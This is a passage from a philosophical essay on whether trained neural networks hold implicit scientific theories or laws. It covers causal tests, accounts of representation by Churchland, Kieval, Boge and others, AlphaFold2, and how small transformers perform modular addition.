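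Researchers can combine the two kinds by comparing the altered network with a system altered in the same way. Richens and Everitt point out that the Othello network still predicted suitable moves when researchers changed its internal board to positions outside its training data. They consider this "much like a causal model". The comparison is fair for the link between a board and its legal moves, because the rules of Othello determine the legal moves for any board, including one that no game could reach. The evidence is weaker for the rules by which a move changes the board.

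### Which results pass

Few of the published experiments were designed as causal tests, but some of them amount to one:

| Result | What changed in the test | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph networks with short messages | The researchers added bodies | A partial pass: the error stayed much lower than with long messages |
| Force formulas from simulated particles | The simulator set masses and positions at random | A pass for the correct formulas, within the simulation |
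| Video networks and moving balls | The simulator set speeds outside the training range | A failure |
| Dark matter formula | Denser halos from the same simulation | Prediction of unseen cases |
| Forces between dust particles | Test data, and two estimates of each mass | Prediction of unseen cases, with a check on consistency |
| Gravity from the solar system | Three later years of the same 31 bodies | Prediction of unseen cases |

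The table omits the orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues because they tested whether it could transfer to a new task, not how it responds to a change in the system.

The formula that Lemos and colleagues extracted in the solar-system study is Newton's law, so it would pass the tests in the first table, but scientists know this from other evidence, not from the three years of test data. Researchers could check the trained network more directly by testing whether it predicts the path of a spacecraft, a body that people have added to the solar system, while the engines are off.

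## The case that a trained network holds an implicit theory

Experiments can establish whether a network has stored a causal law, but whether it has a theory also depends on what a theory is. Many philosophers take a theory to be a set of statements, and a network contains only numbers. Those who think a trained network can hold a theory reply that statements are just one form a theory can take.

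### Theories without sentences

Paul Churchland set out this position in *On the nature of theories* (1989). He starts from the brain, where an animal's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between its neurons. McCauley (1993) explains in *Brainwork* that Churchland regards knowledge in the form of sentences as a small and rather unusual part of what people know. Infants and animals know a great deal without sentences, and so do adults when they ride a bicycle. In *How do neurons know?*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Patricia Churchland likewise notes that she can describe how to change a tyre, but not how she constructs a logical argument.

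Artificial networks, such as one that learns to recognise underwater mines, gave Paul Churchland a model of how such knowledge could work. The activities of the units in a layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Training adjusts the connection weights until different kinds of input land in different regions of this space. A concept is one of these regions. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, describe its prototype as the point or small volume at the centre.

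A theory is the whole arrangement of regions, or what Churchland later called a "sculpted activation-space". The Japanese paper *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観* lists some of the spaces Churchland had in mind, including those for faces, voices, musical instruments, and the heavenly bodies with either the Earth or the Sun at the centre. On this account, to understand something is to activate the right prototype, which doesn't require deriving anything from a stated law. Someone who sees a string sticking out of a bush understands it when the prototype for a rat becomes active and the string turns out to be a tail. The stripes on Jupiter make sense once the planet activates the prototype of a rotating body that can change shape.

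Churchland locates the theory sometimes in the weights and sometimes in the regions they produce, but networks with different weights can produce the same regions, and the same change to their weights can then make their regions differ. Suppose a network classifies an echo as a mine when w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ is greater than zero, where h₁ and h₂ are the activities of two units. One network has weights of 1 and −1, and another has weights of 10 and −10. Both classify an echo as a mine whenever h₁ is greater than h₂, so their regions are the same. If further training raises w₁ by 0.5 in each, the first network now classifies an echo with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1.2 as a mine (1.5 − 1.2 is positive), but the second does not (10.5 − 12 is negative).

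This is why Churchland thinks the weights are needed to explain how concepts change. But Churchland also says that people react to the world in similar ways because their spaces have similar regions, even though their connections differ. McCauley sees a tension between these claims. If a theory were a set of weights, no two physicists would share a theory of gravity. The regions are therefore the better candidate for a theory's content, and the weights for how a brain or network stores it.

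A more serious difficulty is that every trained network has a space with regions, so by this standard every trained network holds a theory. The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues would hold a theory of planetary motion, even though its force predictions were poor. Churchland could accept this and call the theory a bad one, just as a space with the Earth at the centre is a false theory. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), notes that a network's map of human faces can be accurate if the training faces are a representative sample. Churchland judges any set of concepts by how well it explains, predicts and allows people to manipulate things, and by how well it fits with other knowledge. The standard of manipulation resembles the causal tests for learned laws. But if every trained network holds a theory,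 the word "theory" no longer separates a network that has stored a law from one that has stored a fit, and that distinction has to rest entirely on the causal tests.

### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a related view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the internal steps that cause them. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle, which people can trust only because its past predictions were accurate.

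They define a network's *ur-explanation* as the idealised explanation of its behaviour on a range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. These structures are computations over representations. For a pattern of activity to represent a property, they require three things, which they adapt from work by Harding:

- **Information.** The activity correlates with the property well enough for a probe to read it.
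- **Use.** If a researcher removes this information, the network does worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** A researcher can insert activity from another input and make the network treat the present input as if it had the property.

Meeting this standard takes more than a successful probe. The Othello experiments come close, because changing the network's representation of the board changed the moves it predicted.

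If there is something inside the network to describe, an account of the network can be right or wrong about more than its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activity at each layer. For example, there are two ways to find the falling ball's next position after 20 and 45 metres. One is to double 45, subtract 20 and add 10. The other is to subtract 20 from 45 to get 25, the ball's average speed over the last second, then add 10, and add the resulting 35 to 45. Both give 80, and they agree for every other pair of positions, but only the second calculates the speed. If a network computes and uses that speed, the first account is behaviourally faithful and the second is explanatorily faithful as well.

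The comparison requires translating the network's activations, because the network may spread the value 25 over hundreds of units. A flexible enough translation can find almost anything, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed when their probes succeeded on untrained networks. So the requirement that the network *use* the value matters more than the requirement that the values match.

### The argument from success

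Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case on the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam and others used to defend belief in scientific theories. If theories were far from the truth, their success at predicting new phenomena would be a miracle. The version for networks runs as follows:

1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about new cases.
2. If their representations and computations did not correspond even roughly to things and laws in the world, this success would be a miracle.
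3. A straightforward reason for the success is preferable to a miracle.
4. Therefore the representations correspond to real things, and the computations approximate real laws.

They then apply the same argument to the researcher's account of the network. If the account predicts the activity at every layer, and that activity passes the three tests for a representation, they argue that it would be another miracle if the account did not resemble the ur-explanation. Their example of success is an account of a small network that does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. They concede that other published accounts fit less well layer by layer, and that substituting these accounts for the parts of the network they describe changes its performance.

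*The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) gives a reason to accept the second step. A greyscale photograph of Poldrack's cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are far more possible photographs than atoms in the universe. No system can store an answer for each one. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world.

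However, a network can predict a planet's path without representing the law of gravity, because the path is smooth and repeats. Vafa and colleagues' transformer could have succeeded without learning the law, since the test orbits resembled the training orbits. Astronomers before Copernicus also predicted the planets' positions fairly well for centuries using circles centred near the Earth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". The argument therefore requires successes that a network would be unlikely to achieve by fitting the data alone, such as correct predictions after someone has changed the system.

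The second application is stronger because it rests on many detailed predictions about one network and on experiments that alter its activity. But its conclusion is only about the network, and if the network makes mistakes, a faithful account of it will be wrong about the world. Moving from an explanation of the network to a theory of planets still requires the first application or a direct test against planets.

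A faithful account also exists for every network, including one that has memorised random labels. This account is the complete list of calculations that turn an input into an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation". For the orbit transformer, which has 109 million parameters, the list for a single prediction would contain roughly 100 million multiplications. It would prove that the network gives that output, but nobody would learn anything about orbits from it.

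Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want an account that is short and uses the concepts the network has learned. They conjecture that such accounts exist for networks that generalise, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In an appendix, they suggest that the account's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of examples. They say mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the principle holds. The Othello network shows why it is still a conjecture. If that network really works by many separate rules of thumb, an account that is faithful at every layer may have to be long.

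### What stated claims make possible

Vervoort, Shevlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Applied to Scientific Discovery*, use a stricter definition of a theory. They take it to be a system of propositions that rests on a small number of basic hypotheses and includes everything that follows from them. By this definition, they argue, the networks they examined handle laws but not theories. SciNet stored a pendulum's spring constant k and damping b in separate units, but two stored numbers are not the equation

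m·ẍ = −kx − b·ẋ

and the equation is itself only one consequence of Newton's second law, together with assumptions about the forces.

Writing out equations doesn't meet Vervoort and colleagues' standard for a theory either. They discuss *AI Physicist*, a system that Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark described in 2019. It learned how particles move in several simple force fields, turned its results into formulas, and combined formulas that differed only in their constants into what Wu and Tegmark call a "master theory". For example, ẍ = gₓ, ÿ = g_y covers uniform gravity of any strength and direction. Vervoort and colleagues object that Newton's theory unifies laws of different forms, such as those for springs and for gravity, under one principle. In 2021 they found no concrete proposals for automating that step. AI-Newton has since derived Newton's second law from experiments on different kinds of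 system, but it is a program that manipulates formulas, so it doesn't show that a network can hold such a theory in its weights.

Stated claims let people do things that are hard to do with weights, such as reject one claim and keep the rest. To explain the orbit of Uranus, Le Verrier kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. No one could do the same with a network that had accounted for Neptune's pull by learning a slightly wrong law for the Sun's gravity, because nothing in the network would correspond to that assumption.

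People can also use a stated law to derive results that its discoverer didn't have in mind. Newton's law of gravity explains the tides as well as the orbits, whereas a transformer trained on orbits outputs only positions. A teacher can also pass the law on in one line, while copying a network's weights transfers its skill only to another network of the same design.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave the best-known version of the argument about separate claims in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a small network to judge whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true, and trained another on the same sentences plus one more. The two networks' weights differed throughout, and no weight or group of weights held the additional sentence. In everyday psychology, a person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and one belief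 can cause an action while another plays no part. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like their network, people have no beliefs in this sense. The same reasoning suggests that a network whose knowledge is spread over all its weights contains no separate claim that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

### Degrees of explicitness

This objection treats knowledge as either stated or not. In *When is information explicitly represented?* (1990), David Kirsh argued that explicitness depends more on how quickly a system can use the information than on whether it looks like a sentence. The ball's speed is explicit in "25 metres per second". It is less explicit in the positions 20 and 45, which must be subtracted, and even less explicit in a video of the fall.

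Kirsh's standard fits neural networks well. Each unit in a layer typically starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does. Whatever a linear probe can read is therefore available to the next layer in one step, though that layer may not use it. In Liu and colleagues' short-context transformer, a probe could read the force on a planet almost perfectly, so the value of the force is quite explicit by Kirsh's standard. The law is much less explicit, because to obtain it a researcher would have to read the force for many positions, record the distances and search for a formula relating force to distance.

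The same distinction limits one reply to Ramsey and colleagues, which is that a network's activity can contain separate items even if its weights do not. When an Othello network processes a game, researchers can change the represented state of one square and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues had already considered this reply and objected that activity lasts only a moment, while beliefs persist. The reply has a further problem for theories, because the items that researchers find in the activity are usually facts about the present case, such as a particular disc or force, while the law stays in the weights.

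Some networks keep parts of a law separate. Lemos and colleagues designed their solar-system network to keep the force function separate from Newton's second law, so they could replace the function with a formula while keeping the second law. Within the force function, the knowledge was as spread out as in any other network.

Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith offered another reply in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). On their account, children first learn a skill as a fixed procedure, then redescribe what they know in forms they can use more flexibly, until they can put it into words. When Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a house that doesn't exist, younger children mostly changed the shape or size of its parts or left some out, while older ones more often moved parts around or added parts from other things. Both groups could draw a house, but the older children could also work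 with the steps of the procedure separately. If explicit knowledge grows out of skill like this, a network that has only the skill may have the beginnings of a theory.

But Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also argued that ordinary networks stay at the first stage, because nothing leads them to redescribe what they have learned. The knowledge is in the system but not available to it. Symbolic regression doesn't change this, since a separate program redescribes the knowledge and people choose among the results. SymTorch can put the formula back into the network, but this in effect replaces the skill with a description the network didn't produce.

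### One network under every test

Liu and colleagues call what their probes found implicit knowledge. These are the verdicts of the different accounts on the short-context transformer, which carries the force in its activity but states no equation:

| Account | What the transformer offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Churchland | Weights that organise a space of activity | A theory, as in every trained network |
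| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | A probe reads the force, but nobody tested use or misrepresentation | Undecided |
| Kirsh | The force takes one step to read, the law a long search | The force is explicit and the law is not |
| Ramsey and colleagues | No identified group of weights that holds the law alone | No separate claim |
| Clark and Karmiloff-Smith | A skill that the network cannot redescribe | The first stage of knowledge |
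| Vervoort and colleagues | No propositions and no derivations | At most a law |

An experiment could change only some of these verdicts. If researchers altered the network's representation of the force and its predicted next position changed as mechanics requires, the second row would become a yes, or nearly so. The last row would stay the same, because Vervoort and colleagues require propositions. The objection from explicitness is therefore right about what people can do with a theory, but it gives no reason to doubt that a network's computation follows the law.

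### Finding a theory or writing one

If a network holds a law only implicitly, researchers who extract a formula from it may have discovered the law or composed it themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish extraction from post-hoc explanation, which gives a plausible story that matches some of a network's behaviour. But they accept that every explanation depends on the theory and purposes of the person who gives it. For example, researchers often look for concepts in a network's activity with a sparse autoencoder, which relies on the assumption that only a few concepts are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction in the space of that activity. How much detail an explanation should include depends on whether someone wants to steer a network roughly or guarantee its behaviour. In their view, the network determines what there is to explain, but researchers choose how to describe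 it.

In the experiments with graph networks that used short messages, the messages matched the true forces before anyone searched for formulas. The search then described a function that the network was already computing, but it also supplied some of the content. In the solar-system study, for example, the exponent was an exact whole number partly because of the operations that the researchers allowed the search program, PySR, to use.

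In the dark matter case, the researchers contributed more to the result. A faithful description of the network would have reproduced its large errors on the denser halos, but the extracted formula did not. At least for the dense halos, the formula is a new hypothesis that the researchers found using the network.

The difference affects what counts as evidence about a formula. If the formula faithfully describes a network, the network's successes and failures are evidence about the formula, and the formula can predict where the network will fail. Any part of the formula that the researchers wrote themselves needs its own test against the system. Cranmer and colleagues ran such a test by measuring the formula's error on the dense halos separately. Judging the formula by the network's error there would have made it look worse than it was.

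## Whether a network represents its subject as a scientific model does

Scientists learn about the world from models as well as theories, and a model doesn't have to be a list of true statements. It can be a street map, a scale model of a bridge or a set of equations. A network that holds no theory by Vervoort and colleagues' definition might still represent the planets as a scientific model does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* describes scientific representation as a useful relationship between a source, such as a model or theory, and its target in the world. For example, Newton's theory of gravity represents how the planets' positions and velocities change, but not their colours. Philosophers of science disagree about what this relationship requires, and therefore about whether a trained network can have it.

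### Reasoning from a model to the world

Someone who measures a distance on a map and concludes that a walk will take an hour is making a surrogative inference, which means reasoning about a model to learn about its target. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, describe a pattern that amounts to this:

According to the model, P. Therefore, C.

Sometimes C just repeats P. If a hurricane reaches New Orleans in a weather model, forecasters conclude that the real hurricane will reach New Orleans. In other cases C goes further than P. If a larger money supply goes with rising inflation in an economic model, an economist may conclude that increasing the money supply will raise inflation, which turns a correlation into a claim about an intervention. Either conclusion could be false even if the model implies P, so the step from P to C needs a justification.

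On substantive accounts of representation, a model represents its target because of a relation between the two. The model may resemble the target, share its structure, or have parts that stand for parts of the target, which philosophers call denotation. On this view, the ball's step rule supports conclusions about falling because the 10 in it corresponds to the effect of gravity.

Deflationary accounts don't rely on such a relation. *Deflationary representation, inference, and practice* compares them to deflationary views of truth, which describe how people use the word "true" without looking for a deeper property behind the word. Mauricio Suárez's *An inferential conception of scientific representation* gives only two necessary conditions: representation must have a direction (a map represents a city, but the city doesn't represent the map), and the model must let people reason about the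 target. Khalifa and colleagues say that a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified surrogative consequences that answer questions about the target.

Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, objects that this account can't avoid denotation, since an equation's answers can only be about foxes if one of its symbols already stands for foxes. The dispute matters for networks because a long record of correct predictions might justify trusting a network even if nobody knows what its parts stand for.

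### Meaningless weights and toy models

The equation for a damped spring has a constant that stands for the damping, and a physicist can double it to find out what more damping would do. Florian Boge argued in 2022 that a network's weights offer nothing comparable. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) repeats the point that researchers don't use the weights to represent anything about the system. Boge allows that the network's function as a whole might represent something, but only in a limited sense.

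Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Kieval points out in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a linear model can be interpretable even when it has too many terms for anyone to keep in mind. Each coefficient gives the change in the output when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on many others, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated features.

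Emily Sullivan replied to the sceptics in 2023 that networks represent in the way highly idealised "toy" models do. One such model is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which two kinds of counter move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even mild preferences produce a segregated board. Social scientists use the board to reason about cities, though no city looks like it. As Kieval recounts the reply, sceptics demand too close a resemblance, when representation depends on how people interpret a model. Similarly, a photographic negative looks unlike its subject, but anyone who knows that light and dark are swapped can read it.

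Kieval agrees that interpretation matters but thinks people who use networks don't interpret them. Schelling's readers treat counters as households and squares as homes, and they reason about cities by changing the counters' preferences. To use a network, scientists only have to enter the input and read the output. Simplifying assumptions in the data or the network's design don't supply an interpretation.

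Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, reaches a conclusion close to Sullivan's by a different argument. A network's inputs and outputs stand for measured quantities, so the network represents a real target. But Duede finds no general reason to think that the layers in between stand for separate aspects of that target. He compares networks to a model of fluids as points moving on a grid, which captures large-scale flow although its parts don't correspond to parts of a fluid.

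The word "representation" causes part of the confusion. Engineers call the activity in a layer a representation because of what it does in the computation. Duede calls this activity a "learned transformation" and reserves "representation" for a relation to the network's subject. In one of his examples, researchers trained a network to predict, from a material's chemical elements, the energy involved in forming it. The first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they assumed what they needed to show. Each layer transforms the one before it, much as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting. This relation to the previous layer doesn't establish that a layer represents the network's subject.

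Duede also argues that individual units have no stable meaning, because retraining a network changes what every unit contributes. This is true of many networks, but a retrained network can still encode the same content. For example, retraining a graph network with short messages could mix the components of the force differently, but the messages would still encode the force. Much of Duede's case also concerns heat maps that show which parts of an image affected a network's answer. The Othello experiments provide stronger evidence than these maps, because researchers altered the network's activity as well as reading it.

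### Five conditions for a justified inference

Kieval's main argument uses five entitlements that Khalifa and colleagues require, meaning things a scientific community must establish before it can draw conclusions from a model. Their example is a pair of equations:

dx/dt = αx − βxy  and  dy/dt = δxy − γy

These equations have a steady solution at x = γ/δ and y = α/β. With α = 0.5, β = 0.01, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, the solution is x = 200 and y = 50. We can't conclude anything about the world from this until we interpret x and y. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra interpreted x as the number of prey and y as the number of predators, so the solution means that 200 prey and 50 predators can live together in stable numbers.

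| Entitlement | What scientists must establish for predators and prey | Generic network, according to Kieval |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The figures 200 and 50 follow from the equations | Secured, because the network calculates its output |
| Characterization | x can stand for prey, and αx for their growth | Missing |
| Relevance | The simplified equations can answer the question | Secured by choices of design and data processing |
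| Measurement | Counts and birth rates come from sound methods | Secured by choices of inputs and samples |
| No defeaters | No fact, such as a disease among the prey, undermines the conclusion | Not assessed separately |

Characterization takes more than naming symbols. If αx is the growth of the prey, the prey would multiply forever without predators, which no species does, so ecologists debated whether αx could be read this way. Kieval finds no comparable debate about the parts of a generic network, which he defines as a standard design that engineers apply with little regard for what scientists know about the subject. Its users can only draw conclusions about the world from its output. If all five entitlements are necessary for representation, a generic network doesn't represent its target, although its predictions still have content that people can use.

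One option is to say that a thing represents another whenever people use the first to draw conclusions about the second. Suárez's account may allow this, but Kieval worries that it makes representation trivial. A stored list of the ball's positions would then represent falling, since someone could look up 45 metres and conclude that the ball will be there after three seconds. The other option, which Kieval also finds unsatisfying, is to deny that many successful scientific tools represent anything.

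On his account, whether a network represents its target depends on what scientists do with the network, not on the network alone, so the answer can differ even when the weights are identical. If one laboratory worked out what a network's parts stood for and reasoned with them, the network could represent the target for that laboratory but not for another that only read its outputs.

### What a probe explains

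Kieval argues that probes, an obvious candidate for supplying the missing interpretation, mainly explain the network. Even when probes and interventions show that a network uses some information, people may be unable to reason about the target with what they find. Duede similarly distinguishes model-directed interpretation, which explains how a network reaches its output, from world-directed interpretation, which treats its internal activity as a source of facts about the target.

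Liu and colleagues' probes support Kieval's view. The researchers had to know the true forces already to fit the probes, so they learned something about the transformer but nothing new about planets.

The dusty plasma study shows that people can sometimes learn about a network's target from the inside of the network. Yu and colleagues designed one part of their model to compute the forces between plastic spheres, and they used those forces to find an unexpected relation between the spheres' charge and mass. This design let them reason from a part of the model to a feature of the target, which is what characterization is supposed to allow.

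### Architecture as indirect characterization

Kieval's own proposal relies on this kind of design. Engineers who build knowledge of the target into a network's architecture restrict what it can learn, though they don't interpret its parts afterwards. Kieval calls this indirect characterization. If the restrictions fit the target, scientists have some reason to believe that the network's internal activity tracks real structure, even if they can't interpret that activity. He argues that this is enough for the network to represent its target on a deflationary account, and that it distinguishes the network from one that only predicts well.

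New evidence can remove the warrant, which also depends on facts specific to the subject and the design. For example, a restriction that suits a frictionless pendulum may be wrong for an industrial robot.

A design that seems to suit its subject is a reason to look for real structure in the network, but only weak evidence that the structure is there. The design of Cranmer and colleagues' standard graph network seemed to fit mechanics, but the network's leading message components were almost unrelated to the forces. Kieval could answer that messages with 100 components are a poor fit for a force with two or three. That is reasonable, but the researchers needed tests to find out how much the mismatch mattered.

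With short messages, the same design seems to do more than characterize its subject indirectly. The messages match the forces, and symbolic regression can express the edge function as a formula. Researchers can therefore interpret the main parts of the network and reason with them. For example, they can compare the messages at two distances to find how fast the force weakens.

This interpretation needs the same scrutiny as the interpretation of Lotka and Volterra's αx. For gravity, what Khalifa and colleagues call characterization includes working out that the messages are contributions to acceleration rather than forces.

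The graph network has meaningful parts at a level similar to that of the predator–prey equations. Ecologists need a meaning for x, y and the constants, but they don't interpret every arithmetic step when a computer solves the equations. Kieval could point out that nobody has interpreted the individual weights inside the edge function, but those weights are comparable to the arithmetic steps. His distinction between indirect and full characterization therefore looks like a matter of degree, depending on how many of a network's parts people can interpret and how finely. His contrast with generic networks still holds, although a generic network could also become more fully characterized if researchers learned to use its parts to reason about the target.

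### A network without a compact law

Kieval's own example is AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make up its chain. Boge reports that it outperformed about 100 rival methods in a 2020 competition. In two-thirds of the test cases, its predictions were as accurate as the experiments that had determined the shapes.

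Its designers built in the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. If amino acids A and B are 4 units apart and B and C are 5 units apart, then A and C must be between 1 and 9 units apart.

But the same rule holds for any three towns or stars, so it gives scientists reason to think only that the estimated distances describe a possible object, not that they describe how this protein folds. Boge lists more specific knowledge in the design, including the evolutionary history of proteins and the physical forces that act on molecules. If Kieval is right that the warrant comes from knowledge of the target, most of AlphaFold2's warrant must come from constraints like these, and Kieval's own example is the least persuasive constraint.

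No short law of folding has come out of AlphaFold2 comparable to the force formulas from graph networks. Boge quotes a remark from 2020, by a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing understanding of how sequence relates to structure. (The remark predates AlphaFold2's success in the competition, so it concerns the earlier version.)

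Boge also describes a reason people might fail to interpret such a network. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language, and researchers use its name for networks that succeed through misleading cues. In Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem", a network may instead succeed because it has picked up a real feature of the world for which people have no concept yet. Its internal activity would then track real structure, as Kieval hopes, but nobody could say what that structure was.

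In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) defend a version of the no-miracles argument, on which the predictive success of systems such as AlphaFold2 is evidence that they accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. Unlike Kieval's proposal, this argument could also apply to a generic network. The risk is that a network can predict well without representing its target accurately, as the orbit transformer did when it got positions right but forces wrong. A more demanding test of AlphaFold2 would be to change a protein's sequence in ways that alter its shape and check whether the predicted shape changes correctly. Passing this test would be better evidence that the network tracks how sequence determines shape, even if nobody could write down the rule.

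### From representing to explaining

A network could represent its target and still leave people unable to explain anything. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks when someone who learns from a network that something is the case also understands why. Drawing on several theories of understanding, he gives five conditions:

- **E:** There is an explanation, an argument that contains something like a law, cause or mechanism and leaves out irrelevant information.
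- **T:** The explanation is true, or at least fits the important data.
- **B1:** The person accepts it.
- **B2:** The person can reason with it, for example about what would happen in slightly different circumstances.
- **J:** The person has good reason to accept it.

Beisbart applies them to a set of 32 networks that predicted the weather across the globe almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their designers used hardly any knowledge of the weather. One can write each network's prediction as an argument: the input describes the weather now, the weather changes as the network's function specifies, and therefore the output describes the weather later. The second premise might contain a law, but nobody can tell from the network's success whether it does. A conventional simulation, by contrast, contains the equations of fluid flow, which also explain the behaviour of many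 other fluids.

Beisbart leaves open that a network may contain an explanation, but he argues that the people who run it usually don't know whether it does, so they can't accept the explanation or reason with it. They could run the network on altered inputs to see what changes, but he argues that any understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together.

He discusses Lemos and colleagues' solar-system network as an apparent exception and calls it "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers could tell that the network contained Newton's law of gravitation because they had built Newton's second and third laws into it. His description fits the framework, but the way gravity weakens with distance came from the data. Once the researchers had the formula, they could accept it for good reasons and work out that doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter. All five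 conditions are then met, though people reason with the formula and no longer need the network.

Kieval holds that built-in knowledge helps a network represent its target, while Beisbart holds that it reduces the credit the network deserves for the explanation. Both can be right, because knowledge that comes from outside the network gives scientists a reason to trust what the network has learned, but the network did not discover that knowledge.

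A formula doesn't always explain what it describes. Anyone can calculate with Cranmer and colleagues' dark matter formula, but it may summarise a pattern without giving a law or mechanism, so it meets B2 more clearly than E.

### What would count as showing it

The authors don't all discuss the same networks, so most of these verdicts come from applying their standards to the two test cases:

| Author | What would show that a network represents its target | AlphaFold2 | Graph network with short messages |
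|---|---|---|---|
| Boge | Researchers use its internal parts to stand for features of the target | At most as a whole | Yes, for its main parts |
| Sullivan | An interpretation turns facts about the network into sound conclusions about the target | Yes, if there is such an interpretation | Yes |
| Khalifa and colleagues | All five entitlements | Not without characterization | Yes, if the reading of the messages is justified |
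| Kieval | A design that fits what scientists know about the target | Yes | Yes |
| Duede | Inputs and outputs that stand for a real target, plus independent evidence for any claim about the inside | Yes, as an idealised model | Yes, in more detail |
| Rowbottom and colleagues | Predictive success that accurate representation explains best | Yes | Yes, if it predicts well enough |
| Beisbart (on understanding) | A correct explanation that people know, accept with reason and can use | No | Yes, once they have a formula that explains |

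Almost all of them could accept the graph network, so they disagree mainly about networks like AlphaFold2, which predict well and contain built-in knowledge but have few parts people can interpret. If biologists learned what more of AlphaFold2's parts stood for and used them to reason about folding, it would come closer to meeting the standards set by Boge and by Khalifa and colleagues, even though its weights would be the same.

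## Whether a trained network has a single correct reading

Even if biologists learned to interpret more of AlphaFold2's parts, two groups might reach different interpretations that both fit the evidence. A critic could conclude that no trained network holds one particular theory, because several theories fit it equally well. This objection combines two claims. The first is that networks with the same behaviour can compute it in different ways, which is a minor problem because researchers can look inside the networks and find the difference. The second is that a single network can support several incompatible descriptions of what it computes. This is more serious, because even complete access to the network's activity might not settle which description is right.

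### Adding by rotation

The clearest evidence about different calculations comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap round, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add the numbers 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also answered almost all the others correctly. The researchers then worked out its method from its weights and activity.

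The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a clock with 12 hours, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. Their coordinates (cosine first, then sine) are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The standard formulas for adding two angles α and β give

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β = 0.5·0 + 0.87·1 = 0.87

sin(α + β) = sin α·cos β + cos α·sin β = −0.87·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5

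The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network widened this gap by adding up the scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart respectively. If the circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

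A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five patterns from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other patterns instead improved its performance slightly. This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles to add.

### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that not every network adds this way. They trained two small transformers on the numbers 0 to 58. One had a standard design, and the other had fixed attention weights. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned to add. But rotation requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do only if its weights depend on the input.

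The network with fixed attention used a method the researchers call Pizza, in contrast to the rotating Clock. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers. These are some examples on a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Halfway point | Its angle |
|---|---|---:|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.25, 0.07) | 15° |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | (−0.93, −0.25) | 195° |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | (0, 0) | none |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | (0, 0) | none |

The angles 15 and 195 degrees lie on the same line through the centre. The halfway point of every pair that adds up to 1 is on this line, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to work out which line the halfway point is on, much like finding which opposite pair of pizza slices contains it. This takes averages and absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

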